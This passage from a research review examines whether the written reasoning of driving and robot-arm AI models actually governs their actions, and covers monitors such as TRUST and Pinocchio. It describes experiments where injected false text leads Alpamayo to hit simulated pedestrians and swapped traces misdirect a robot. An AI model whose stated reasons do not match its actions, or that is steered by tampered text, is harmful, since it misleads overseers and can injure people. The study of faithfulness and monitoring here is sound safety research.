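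Shou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *HALO*. They trained a model to write about the task, predict an image of the end of the current sub-task, and then act. They measured each part separately on 50 simulated two-armed tasks, both in clean scenes like those in the training data and in altered scenes.

| What the model produces before it acts | Clean scenes | Altered scenes |
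|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% | 21.2% |
| Text | 76.1% | 22.5% |
| Picture | 77.8% | 18.3% |
| Text and picture | 80.5% | 26.4% |

Pictures alone helped in clean scenes but caused a 3-point loss in altered ones. Each figure comes from 5,000 attempts, so the loss is unlikely to be chance. It may occur because the predicted image of an unfamiliar scene contains mistakes, which the policy then follows. Describing the task in words first may lead to a better image. Shou and colleagues didn't measure the images' accuracy, at least not separately for these versions, and had no silent version.

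Predicted images can be rather poor. Ralls reports that repeating the previous frame came closer to the real next frame than Dynin-Robotics' prediction did. Lee and colleagues argue that measures of the whole image miss the small part that an action changes. The objection is fair, since most of the table looks the same from one moment to the next, but they haven't yet measured the changed part separately.

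On a real robot arm, Dynin-Robotics averaged 78.4% over four tasks and π0.5 averaged 76.9%. Dynin-Robotics scored highest on stacking cubes in the colour order given in the instruction, with 68.5% against 64.0% for π0.5 and 42.0% for Nvidia's Cosmos Policy. Cosmos Policy scored highest on the other three tasks.

### Why the results differ

Few of these experiments ran all three versions, and in most of them something besides the plan also changed:

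| Experiment | No text | Silent | Writing | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, blocks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the writing version learned by reward |
| Lin and colleagues, driving | Yes | Yes, action first | Yes | The order used in training, except in the mixed network |
| Lin and colleagues, LIBERO-90 | Another group's result | Yes, action first | Yes | Possibly which failed attempts counted |
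| *ARC* | Yes | No | Yes | A separate VLM wrote the text |
| Lee and colleagues | Only in part | Yes | Yes, with pictures | The mode of prediction |
| Shou and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Training with or without plans |

Only the driving tests come close to the full design. In those tests, plans helped in training but slightly hurt when a strong network wrote them before acting. The block-pushing results may differ partly because of the type of task. Choosing a turn from a single image leaves nothing to keep track of, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only short tasks. Arranging blocks takes many moves, some of which fail. Lin and colleagues also used a network trained to decide directly, whereas the planner in R³ has to guide a policy it can't change.

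Language probably matters as well. With ARC, Cosmos3 gained 12 points on ordinary tasks and 50 on tasks chosen to require reasoning. The policy and the method were the same, so the tasks must account for most of the difference. But the gain on reasoning tasks may come from the separate VLM's knowledge rather than from writing. Reading signs in a car park also requires interpretation, and the text didn't help the stronger networks there.

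Lee and colleagues measured how much a policy relies on language by replacing the instruction with a random string of the same length. The success rate of π0.5 fell by 30 points when it had to select a fruit and by 16 when it had to insert a flower. Mimic-Video, a policy based on a video generator, did no worse with the random string on either task. Reliance on language therefore depends partly on the policy, so labelling a task "language-heavy" isn't enough to predict whether a written plan will help. None of the six experiments combined this test with the three versions.

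The strength of the base model can't explain the disagreement by itself. The driving tests, which used the same architecture throughout, are good evidence that traces help weaker models more. But the Xiaomi group's study of individual fields found the reverse, with traces hurting one of its weakest VLMs and helping its strongest. ARC also improved two capable policies. The rewritten driving traces suggest a better explanation, that text helps when it is more reliable than what the network would infer from the image alone. Text therefore has to be more reliable to help a strong network, and poor traces may not be reliable enough.

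Other results bear more directly on what the text should contain. Wu and colleagues added the positions of the gripper and the blocks to their traces, in the style of Zawalski and colleagues, and average success after stage 1 fell from about 35% to 33%. The positions came from the simulator, so incorrect labels can't explain the drop. The group suggests that its tasks depend more on tracking progress than on locating blocks. A post from the Stanford AI Lab similarly criticises models that fill in the same fixed template at every step. ARC's fields, like the self-refined traces in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, concentrate on what is relevant to the next action. These results favour text that is relevant to the next decision, but they come from comparisons between versions that all write text, so they don't show that such text has to be written at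 run time.

The effect of the training method is the hardest to judge. R³ compares planners with and without reasoning after stage 1, before any reinforcement learning. The planner that wrote its reasoning was already ahead on the new tasks, by 35% to 29%, but most of that lead came from a single task, arranging blocks in a diagonal line. There was no silent planner at that stage. ARC's contradictory traces probably make its policy depend more on the text, but the reported results don't isolate their effect.

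Two more tests would largely show whether writing the plan at run time helps. One would use reward to train an R³ planner to give commands without reasoning. The other would train an ARC policy with the traces hidden half the time, then run it on the original instruction alone. On a real robot, both tests would also have to count the time spent writing.

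## Alpamayo, a driving model whose stated reasons can be checked

Most of the experiments so far measured whether a written plan makes a model succeed more often, and only a few changed the text to see whether the model follows it. This is easier to study in driving. A car has only a few manoeuvres, so software can compare "slow down" with a planned path more easily than it can compare "pick up the soup" with the motion of an arm. A simulator can also show whether a false reason ends in a crash. Much of this work uses Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs from Nvidia. Alpamayo writes a sentence stating its next manoeuvre and the reason for it, such as stopping because a pedestrian is in the lane, and then produces a path for the next six seconds.

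Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first version. A VLM receives images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion, and writes the text. A second module then generates the path as a series of accelerations and curvatures. This module uses the VLM's internal state for the images and motion as well as the text, so the design doesn't force the path to follow the text. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.5 as the same design with a stronger VLM, more training data and extra reinforcement learning to make the text and the path agree.

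### How Nvidia produced the reasons

Nvidia's team found three faults in the explanations that came with earlier driving recordings. Some were vague, such as advice to be cautious. Others mentioned things that had no bearing on the driving, like sunny weather. And because the annotators had watched the whole video, an explanation could cite an event that had not yet happened when the driver acted.

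The team's own collection, called Chain of Causation, has 700,000 video segments. The procedure for human annotators separates the past from the future:

1. For each clip in which the car changes what it is doing, the annotators work from a moment about half a second before the change.
2. An annotator watches the two seconds before that moment and lists what might matter, such as a red light or a stopped car.
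3. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and picks what the car did from a fixed list, with at most one decision about speed ("yield") and one about steering ("lane change").
4. The annotator writes a short explanation that links the decision to causes from step 2.

The team wants people to label or verify about a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 label the rest. These models also receive the future part of the clip, and only an instruction in the prompt limits them to causes from the first two seconds.

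GPT-5 checked the results by answering true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its answers agreed with people's 92% of the time. By this measure, the new explanations scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 may well overrate text that it helped to write, though its agreement with people makes this less of a concern. As with the traces of Zawalski and colleagues, the reasons given in the explanations are not the driver's own.

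After learning to reproduce these explanations, the model goes through reinforcement learning with three rewards. A reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5 against the reference explanation. A set of rules gives 1 point if the manoeuvre in the text matches the path, and 0 otherwise. The last reward favours paths that are smooth, avoid collisions and stay close to the human driver's.

### What the text adds to the driving

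Nvidia's team trained versions of the same small network, with half a billion parameters, to produce only a path, to name the manoeuvre first, or to write the full explanation first. The error in this table is the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of six paths from the model. This measure is generous because a car can drive only one of the six.

| What the model produces | Error, ordinary scenes | Error, difficult scenes |
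|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Manoeuvre, then path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Explanation, then path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

The explanation reduced the error by 5% in ordinary scenes and by 13% in difficult ones. About half of the gain in difficult scenes came from naming the manoeuvre. Similarly, the Xiaomi group found that a robot arm benefits most from text about its next movement.

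*Alpamayo-R1* also reports a simulator test of 75 difficult scenarios, each 20 seconds long. The car left the road 35% less often than with a path-only model and had 25% fewer close encounters, but with so few scenarios, each percentage may reflect only a handful of events. The test didn't include the same model driving without writing text, so it doesn't show how much writing the text while driving helps. Reinforcement learning raised the grade for reasoning by 45% and the agreement between text and path by 37%, but both figures measure roughly what the training rewarded.

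### When a reason is faithful

Better driving makes the text functional, in the terms of Foutter and colleagues, but not necessarily faithful. They divide the text into a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre such as "turn right" (z₃). With o for the observation and a for the path, a faithful policy works as a chain:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) p(z₂ | z₁) p(z₃ | z₂) p(a | z₃)

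This formula includes the observation o only in the factor for the scene description, whereas the general formula for a policy that plans includes it in every factor. The scene can therefore affect the path only through the text. If someone replaces "keep to the lane" with "turn right", the path has to turn right, whatever the cameras show.

Taken literally, this condition is too strict for a car. The words "turn right" don't give the angle of the junction or the position of the kerb, so a path based on them alone would soon leave the road. A workable version would use the text to choose the manoeuvre and the images to work out the details.

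To test the condition directly, someone has to rewrite the text and watch the path. Foutter and colleagues consider that impractical as a training objective, so they use a weaker test that needs only the text and path the model has already produced. A judge looks at five pairs and gives each a score R of 1 if the later item fits the earlier one, and 0 if it doesn't. The result is the product

F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

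A single mismatch makes F zero. The last pair compares the path with the justification, to catch a path that fits the named manoeuvre but not the reason given for it. The consistency reward in Alpamayo's own training covers only one of the five pairs, the manoeuvre and the path.

A faithful policy must pass this check. If the light ahead is red, the description mentions it, the justification follows from the description, "stop" follows from the justification, and the path follows from "stop". Every pair fits, so F is 1, and a policy with a lower score must have a break somewhere in the chain. This holds if the judge makes no mistakes and each step follows sensibly from the one before. The second condition is needed because a policy that always turned left after writing "turn right" would depend entirely on its text and still fail.

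An unfaithful policy can pass too. For example, the path module might ignore the text and brake because of the red light in the image, while the VLM processes the same image and writes that the car should stop for the red light. All five pairs fit and F is again 1, but the car still brakes if someone changes the text to "accelerate". The test can therefore expose some unfaithful policies, but passing it doesn't prove that a policy is faithful.

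### Changing the text and watching the car

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber did rewrite the text. They tested both versions of Alpamayo and a third driving model, ORION, in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, they replaced Alpamayo's sentence with one about stopping for a pedestrian, stopping for a parked car, or accelerating because the road was clear. As a control, they put the model's own sentence through the same procedure, and the predicted path did not change. The first two columns of figures show the change in how far the model planned to travel in two seconds. For the last column, the car drove with the new text throughout.

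| Text | R1, planned distance | 1.5, planned distance | 1.5, distance driven after 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.04 m | −0.35 m | −14.9 m |
| Stop for a car | −0.07 m | −0.39 m | −20.1 m |
| Accelerate | +0.05 m | +0.08 m | +0.2 m |
| The model's own text | 0 | 0 | −0.6 m |

The last two figures in the right-hand column could be due to chance. The others show version 1.5 braking for things that exist only in its text. On another empty road, the model had written about speed bumps and animals that weren't there and failed to finish in all four attempts. With the sentence about accelerating, it finished all four.

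For the sentences about stopping, the effect on the planned distance was six to eight times larger in version 1.5 than in R1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra reinforcement learning. That is plausible because this training rewarded agreement, but version 1.5 also has a different VLM and more data.

ORION's text also affected its path, but not through its meaning. With text about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light, ORION drove faster, at about 8.2 metres a second compared with 6.5 with its own text. One text that did slow ORION slowed it just as much when the words were in random order. Replacing the text with repetitions of the word "depicts" slowed it even more, and the effect mostly grew with the number of repetitions.

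Checking whether text and movement agree would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. When a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, ORION's movement matched its stated action 92% of the time, compared with only 13% for Alpamayo 1.5. ORION probably scores well because its text and its path both respond to the same images. Alpamayo brakes early and is already crawling while its stated action is still to slow down, which counts as a mismatch. ORION is therefore a real example of the unfaithful policy in the red-light example, and a model whose text does affect its path can score low because of bad timing.

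Dependence on the text also means that false text can mislead the model. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in the simulated road and replaced the model's text with repeated statements that the road was clear. With its own text, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, so the images can evidently override the text if the obstacle is conspicuous enough.

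These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. Alpamayo learned from real video, and a network that has trouble interpreting simulated images may rely more on its text. ORION learned from CARLA data, so it didn't have this disadvantage. But an Alpamayo model that misreads a real scene, for example in unusual weather, might also rely more on its text, and a wrong sentence would then matter most when the images are least reliable. In the tests with a pedestrian in the lane, 17% to 19% of version 1.5's texts mentioned something that wasn't there or an action that wasn't happening.

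### Pinocchio, a critic that rewards consistent text

The text's accuracy matters if it can make a car brake or crash, and better driving doesn't guarantee accurate text. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then measured which version's path was closer to the human driver's, separately for steering and speed.

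Steering improved most reliably when the text had also improved, but it often improved when both texts described the scene wrongly, and even when the annotator preferred the earlier text. When the two texts were of similar quality, speed improved by about the same amount whether or not they fitted the scene. Training can therefore improve the path without improving the text, as might be expected when one of the rewards is for the path itself. The text may still have influenced the path, because even a wrong sentence can do so, as the collisions in CARLA show. Some of these comparisons also rest on few cases, because the 200 scenes are divided into six groups.

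Foutter and colleagues then trained their own planner to write more consistent text. Their critic, Pinocchio, is a VLM with 4 billion parameters that estimates the probability that a pair is consistent. They trained it on 40,000 examples, half of which contained a deliberate error, such as a justification from a different scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the pairs. On a sample of 100 texts, Gemini's labels matched the majority judgement of four people 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. On new examples, Pinocchio was 87% accurate, with correct and incorrect pairs weighted equally.

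During reinforcement learning, the planner received one reward for planning a path close to the human driver's and another equal to the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities. The sum replaces the product F and gives partial credit, so the planner can learn from fixing one pair at a time. The team trained the planner on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. They compared it with other planners, including one whose critic was a general VLM that compared the text with a reference explanation, as in Alpamayo's training.

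| German scenes | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for path only | Path and reference explanation | Path and Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits the image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification fits the description | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Manoeuvre fits the justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path fits the manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
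| Path fits the justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five fit | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average path error | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

Rewarding only the path raised the share of fully consistent texts by 16 points, so better driving and better text often go together. Pinocchio added another 18 points but slightly increased the path error. It beat the reference explanation by 4 points, though part of that lead may come from the grading, because Gemini judged the final results and had also supplied the labels Pinocchio learned from. Scene descriptions, which a person would probably read first, were better with the reference explanation. Even with Pinocchio, nearly 4 in 10 outputs contained at least one mismatch.

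These figures measure only consistency. A test with altered images comes somewhat closer to measuring faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 of the German scenes and to judge whether the text and the path responded to them.

| 66 scenes with a painted hazard | Text responded | Path responded | Both, for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
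| Planner trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Planner trained on the path only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo that Foutter and colleagues report in the last column is a difference between five scenes and three. In the middle columns, the Pinocchio planner's path responded in 21 scenes but its text in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the path apparently changed because of something the text didn't take into account, unless the planner slowed down for another reason. This suggests that even a planner trained for consistent text can react to an image without going through the text. That is good for the person in the road, but anyone relying on the text to anticipate the car would have been misled. In one scene with a painted cyclist, Alpamayo failed in the opposite way, writing that it would yield and then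 steering without slowing down.

### TRUST, a monitor that corrects the text as it appears

Pinocchio changes how a planner learns. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, leave Alpamayo 1.5 as it is and correct its text while it is writing. Their method, TRUST, uses a separate VLM with 4 billion parameters. It receives the same images as Alpamayo and the text so far, and estimates the probability that the finished text will be correct:

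V = Pr(finished text is correct | images, text so far)

To train TRUST, the group had Alpamayo write six texts for each scene and kept the scenes where the texts contradicted one another. If one text describes the car following a vehicle and another describes an empty lane ahead, at least one must be wrong. Claude Opus 5 then labelled each text, counting it as correct only if the images supported its claims and the manoeuvre suited the scene. The group dropped the texts that Claude couldn't decide on, which left 49,303 for training. TRUST learned to predict the final label from every partial version of a text.

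As Alpamayo writes, TRUST computes V before each token. If V is above a threshold, Alpamayo continues undisturbed. If V is lower, TRUST takes the ten tokens that Alpamayo considers most likely and tries each one as the continuation. It then changes their probabilities:

new weight of token w = Alpamayo's probability of w × exp(β × g(w))

Here g(w) is the log odds that the text will end up correct if it continues with w, and β sets the strength of the correction. The group used β = 15, so if one token's g is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 4.5. In one scene, Alpamayo had written that it should move left around a stopped vehicle that didn't exist. With TRUST, it wrote that it should stop for a real stop sign ahead.

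The group tested the monitor on 730 new texts, and it agreed with the judge on 88.9% of them. A monitor that accepted every text would have agreed on 75.9%, the share that were correct. TRUST caught 86.4% of the incorrect texts and raised a false alarm on 10.3% of the correct ones, so about one alarm in four was false. Steering raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%. It corrected 76.1% of the incorrect texts but introduced errors into 5.6% of the correct ones. In a simpler method with the same monitor, Alpamayo writes four complete texts and the one with the highest V is chosen. This method reached 85.9%, but it can't help when all four texts are wrong.

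Claude Opus 5 produced both the training labels and these results, so TRUST may partly have learned that model's habits. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged a random sample of 100 scenes, the share of correct texts rose from 67.8% to 79.5%, and the monitor caught 71.2% of the incorrect ones. The gain is nearly as large as with Claude Opus 5, but a monitor that misses more than a quarter of the errors is noticeably less useful as a safeguard.

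The group then had the model drive in Nvidia's simulator, AlpaSim, through 888 clips rebuilt from real recordings. It also reported results for the 300 hardest clips, those in which Alpamayo without TRUST had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path.

| | Without TRUST | Best of four texts | With TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard clips: collisions | 15.33% | 15.33% | 10.67% |
| Hard clips: close encounters | 5.00% | 3.67% | 6.00% |
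| Hard clips: left the road | 27.00% | 24.33% | 24.67% |
| Hard clips: largest distance from recorded path | 67.3 m | 61.7 m | 59.6 m |
| All clips: collisions | 16.22% | 16.33% | 15.32% |
| All clips: largest distance from recorded path | 28.0 m | 27.0 m | 26.4 m |

Collisions in the hard clips fell by 30%, from 46 to 32, which is statistically significant. Over all 888 clips they fell from 144 to 136, which isn't. Collisions in the other 588 clips therefore rose slightly, from 98 to 104. That increase could easily be chance, but TRUST had no measurable safety benefit in those clips, which make up two thirds of the total. The hard clips are the ones where Alpamayo drove somewhere other than where the human did. They weren't more dangerous to begin with, since their collision rate was slightly below average.

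The way the group chose the hard clips also exaggerates TRUST's benefit. Alpamayo's output is partly random, so some of its worst runs were unlucky, and a second attempt at the same clips would probably go better even with the same model. The opposite happened on the other clips, where the largest distance from the recorded path rose from about 8.0 to 9.5 metres with TRUST, and to 9.3 metres with the best of four texts. The 5.9% reduction over all clips isn't affected by this selection and is significant, so TRUST does seem to keep the car somewhat closer to the human's path. Luck is a weaker explanation for the fall in collisions, because the group didn't select the clips by collisions and the best of four texts left the number unchanged. Running Alpamayo a second time without TRUST on the same 300 clips would show how much of the improvement was luck.

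Karnik and colleagues argue that the car drives better because it acts on the corrected text. In the hard clips, statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total loss of speed just after them nearly tripled. The car exceeded the human driver's speed by 2.27 metres a second on average, down from 2.57. But a car that slows down after writing about braking may be responding to the images that led it to write the text, as ORION probably does. The experiments in CARLA are better evidence because they changed the text but not the images. Karnik and colleagues also changed only the text in one example, where Alpamayo was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow but had written about the green light for traffic going straight on. When they substituted a sentence about stopping for the arrow, its path slowed towards a stop, and the path error fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

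TRUST adds about 81% to the computing time, because the monitor scores ten possible tokens whenever it intervenes. Each decision took 2.27 seconds on an Nvidia H100, during which a car at 50 km/h covers more than 30 metres. Nvidia's team reports 99 milliseconds for R1 in road tests, so TRUST would have to be much faster for use in traffic. Correcting the text also helps only if the model acts on it. With DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model, TRUST made the text more accurate but left the success rate almost unchanged. Another method, SEAL, leaves the text unchanged and selects actions that match it.

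## DeepThinkVLA, a robot model whose plan was edited to see what changed

DeepThinkVLA controls a simulated robot arm and writes a trace in ordinary text before every chunk of ten movements. A researcher can pause the model after it writes the trace, change the words and see what the arm does. Two outside groups did this in 2026. One found that the text can change which task the arm carries out, and the other found that deleting the text made no measurable difference to the success rate.

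### How the model learned to write traces

In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) started from π0-FAST, an existing VLA that writes no text, and labelled the LIBERO demonstrations with traces. They used a large VLM to describe where the objects were and name the next sub-task at each moment when the gripper opened or closed. They then trained a smaller VLM on these labels and used it to label the frames in between, for a total of 273,465 frames. For turning on a stove, a trace might place the stove on the right with the arm near it, and end with "Turn the knob on the stove."

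The model first learned to reproduce the traces and movements, then trained with reinforcement learning. It attempted each task several times in the simulator, and training made the traces and movements from successful attempts more likely. It received a reward for completing the task and a small extra reward for a correctly formatted trace. The reward did not depend on whether the trace was true or matched the movement.

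DeepThinkVLA writes its trace one token at a time but outputs all 70 numbers of an action chunk at once. When Yin and colleagues trained π0-FAST on the same traces without changing how it produces movements, its success rate on LIBERO fell from 85.5% to 81.3%, and each decision took four times as long. With the change to outputting each chunk at once, the model reached 96.8% before reinforcement learning and 97.0% after it.

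The new design and the reinforcement learning account for most of that improvement. The same network, trained in the same way but without traces, scored 93.8%, so the traces added 3.2 points. Most of that gain came from training on them. When Yin and colleagues replaced the finished model's traces with a blank, it still scored 96.5%. The remaining half point could be due to chance, even with 2,000 attempts per version, and writing the traces makes the model take about eight times as long to decide.

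Random text had a different effect from a blank. The top row in this table comes from the model before reinforcement learning.

| Text before the movements | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | 99.0% | 97.2% | 96.8% | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Blank | 99.0% | 97.2% | 96.0% | 93.6% | 96.5% |
| Random tokens | 97.8% | 94.4% | 60.2% | 87.8% | 85.1% |

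Yin and colleagues explain this with two channels. The model uses a coherent trace if there is one, and without a trace it falls back on what it has learned to do from the images. Random tokens take the place of a trace but don't point to any sub-task. They do the most damage in LIBERO-Goal, where the image can't show which of the ten tasks the user wants. The instruction was still present and correct, so the random text must have interfered with the model's use of it.

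The DeepThinkVLA paper also claims that reinforcement learning turned the traces from imitation into reasoning that affects the movements. Its main evidence is a test with restricted joints, in which the arm has to move differently to do the same task. Success there was 64.8% before reinforcement learning and 72.6% after it. But blanking the trace lowered success by 4.3 points before and 3.8 points after. If reinforcement learning had made the model depend more on its text, the drop should have grown. It seems instead to have improved the movements, since success rose by about 8 points with or without a trace.

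### Four combinations of instruction and trace

A blank trace shows whether the model needs the text, but not whether it would follow text that disagreed with its instruction. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* with a program that edits the instruction or the trace so that the two disagree. It replaces each object name with another from a list of 29, using the same replacement wherever the name occurs, and leaves the other words unchanged. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

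The group used LIBERO-Goal, with 600 attempts for each combination:

| Instruction | Trace | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | The model's own, written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Inserted, written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

To produce the inserted traces, the group ran the model twice for every chunk. The first run used the current image and the correct instruction, and the group kept the trace and discarded the movements. The second run used the same image, the swapped instruction and the trace from the first run, and the robot carried out the resulting movements.

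The important comparison is between the bottom two rows. Both start from the same positions with the same wrong instruction, and the image fits all ten tasks equally well, so only the inserted trace names the right objects. The correct trace raised success by 47.8 points, and the rate rose in all ten tasks. The two success rates would be about the same if the model ignored its trace, or if the trace only repeated what the image showed. If the trace made no difference, each task's rate would be as likely to fall as to rise, and all ten would rise by chance about once in a thousand experiments.

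The trace is therefore at least partly faithful. The evidence is stronger than in Zawalski and colleagues' correction experiment, in which success rose from 32% to 80% after a person who could see the problem rewrote the traces, because the text inserted here was the model's own and did not add new information from a person.

The effect varied widely between tasks. Given the swapped instruction, the robot turned on the stove in 3% of attempts with its own trace and in 90% with the inserted one. It put the wine bottle on the rack in 0% and 10% of attempts, respectively.

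### Why the prediction failed

Before running the last combination, Trinh and colleagues wrote down their hypothesis that the trace, not the instruction, determines which object the robot goes for. If so, a correct trace should recover nearly all the success lost to a wrong instruction, leaving the success rate only 5 to 15 points below normal. It was 38.0 points below normal, so the prediction failed.

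The most likely reason is that the instruction still matters after the model has written its trace. The part of the network that produces movements receives both texts, so a wrong instruction can keep steering the arm towards the wrong task. The hypothesis also implied that a wrong trace would do more harm than a wrong instruction, but the drop was 20.8 points with a wrong trace and a correct instruction, and 38.0 points with the reverse. The group reports no significance test for this difference because it had calculated beforehand that ten tasks would probably be too few to detect one. The two swaps also differed slightly, since the replacement names changed from attempt to attempt in the trace but stayed fixed for each task in the instruction.

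Other models may weigh the trace and the instruction differently. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA, another robot-arm policy, in which the trace described one task and the instruction another. GraspVLA completed the task in the trace in 94% of attempts and never completed the task in the instruction.

The group concedes several other possible influences on its results:

- The inserted trace replaced a wrong one, so some of the gain may come from removing bad text and not from adding good text. An empty trace with the swapped instruction would separate the two. It might do better than 11.5%, because "turn on the cream cheese box" still contains "turn on", which fits only one of the ten tasks.
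- Inserting a trace changes the format of the input. The markers at the start and end of the trace appear twice, for example. The group checked this at a single moment by reinserting the model's own trace. The first movement changed by up to a quarter of its largest component, and the effect on success is unknown.
- Two conflicting texts may confuse the model, whichever of them is wrong. Some of the 38-point gap could come from the conflict itself.
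- Most names on the list belong to objects that aren't in the LIBERO-Goal scene, so many swapped instructions were impossible to carry out. The trace might have less influence against a wrong instruction that the robot could actually follow.

The format change can't explain the main result, because the extra markers contain no information about which of the ten tasks is correct. But the change could make the effect look larger or smaller than it is.

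The simulator recorded only whether the robot completed the original task, so the 20.8-point loss from a swapped trace doesn't show that the robot went for the object named in the trace. It could also have hesitated or missed. The group looked at recordings of five attempts to turn on the stove with swapped traces. The robot succeeded in the three attempts where the trace named objects that weren't on the table (a basket, a moka pot and milk). In the other two, the trace named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it and failed the task. Five attempts at one task are very little evidence, but if the pattern holds, the 20.8-point average combines swaps that do almost no harm with swaps that usually make the robot fail.

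Anyone who can alter a robot's trace before it moves may be able to misdirect it, so developers need to protect the trace as carefully as the instruction.

### More accurate text, the same success rate

Karnik and colleagues tried to improve the robot by making its traces more accurate. They trained a version of TRUST, their method for correcting text as a model writes it, on 47,298 of DeepThinkVLA's traces. They tested it on LIBERO-Plus because the model has almost no room to improve on ordinary LIBERO.

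The traces needed correcting. Yin and colleagues had checked 1,000 of them with a program that looked for certain kinds of words, and over 99% mentioned an object, a position and an action, but a trace can mention all three and still be false. Karnik and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 compare traces with the images, and it found a false claim or an unsuitable next step in 42.8% of the traces. That figure probably overstates how often the model makes such errors, because Karnik and colleagues collected the traces from scenes in which the model had contradicted itself.

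| Type of claim | Correct without TRUST | Correct with TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the gripper is holding the object | 69.3% | 90.2% |
| What to do next | 68.8% | 85.9% |
| Where things are | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| Which object it is | 94.4% | 93.1% |

TRUST greatly improved the claims about the grasp and the next action, which seem the most relevant to moving an arm. Yet over 1,509 attempts, the success rate fell from 78.86% to 78.26%. TRUST turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. These counts give a rough margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way for the change, so TRUST is unlikely to have raised the success rate by more than one point.

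To find out why, the group replaced the traces directly, using the same 100 attempts each time. The last column gives the 95% interval for the change in points.

| Text before the movements | Success rate | Change from own trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | 86% | – |
| A correct trace | 89% | −2 to 8 |
| Grasp claims reversed | 87% | −4 to 6 |
| Objects changed | 87% | −5 to 7 |
| Positions changed | 88% | −3 to 8 |
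| Next action reversed | 91% | 0 to 10 |
| Gibberish | 90% | −1 to 9 |
| No text | 91% | 0 to 10 |

None of the changes is statistically significant, and their order is almost the reverse of what would be expected if the model acted on its text. Success was 5 points higher when the next action was reversed, for example by replacing "grasp" with "release", although this edit should ruin most attempts if the robot follows the trace. The gripper also came no closer to the right object with a correct trace than with the model's own.

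The edits did change the robot's movements. The gripper command differed from the original run in 19% to 27% of the edited chunks, depending on the edit. Some of these may be differences in timing, because a gripper that closes one chunk earlier counts as different. Gibberish changed the command in 22% of chunks, more than reversing the next action did, so the amount of change had little to do with the edit's meaning.

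The model's training may partly explain this. Reinforcement learning rewarded success regardless of what the trace contained. If a large share of the traces contain mistakes, a policy that followed every trace would fail more often than one that relied on the camera when the two disagreed, so the reward would favour policies that ignore some of their own text. Alpamayo 1.5, whose driving did improve with TRUST, had been rewarded for agreement between text and path.

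### When a stated grasp should happen

Karnik and colleagues also compared the text with the movement of the gripper's fingers. About 81% of the traces included an intention to grasp or release something. In the chunk that followed, the fingers moved more than 2 mm in the intended direction in 9.0% of cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. They hardly moved in the other 76.1%.

Timing probably explains much of the low 9.0% score. The training labels name the next sub-task, and a sub-task lasts from one change of the gripper to the next. While the arm travels towards the butter, every trace may mention picking it up, though the fingers should close only at the end. Suppose a hypothetical task takes 150 steps, or 15 chunks, and the fingers move in two of those chunks, once to close and once to open. If every trace mentions a grasp or a release, even a robot that did exactly what it wrote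 would show a matching movement in only 2 of 15 chunks, for a score of 13%.

Early statements don't explain movements in the wrong direction as easily. When the fingers did move, they moved the stated way only 37.5% of the time. The mismatch was worst for stated releases, where the fingers closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%. Timing may still contribute, because the labels switch to the next sub-task as soon as the gripper changes, so the trace may already include the release while the fingers are still closing. Mistakes in the text could also contribute. In one attempt, according to the trace, the robot was holding a moka pot and should put it on the stove, but the gripper was empty. Closing the fingers around the pot would be correct in that case, even though it would contradict the trace.

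Results with TRUST fit that second explanation. The share of matching movements rose from 9.0% to 14.0%, and the share of opposite ones fell from 14.9% to 10.4%. The fingers moved about as often as before, in 24% of cases, and the robot succeeded no more often. The text may just describe better what the gripper was going to do anyway. A fairer test would compare each statement with the next time the gripper opens or closes, however many chunks later.

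### How far the two studies agree

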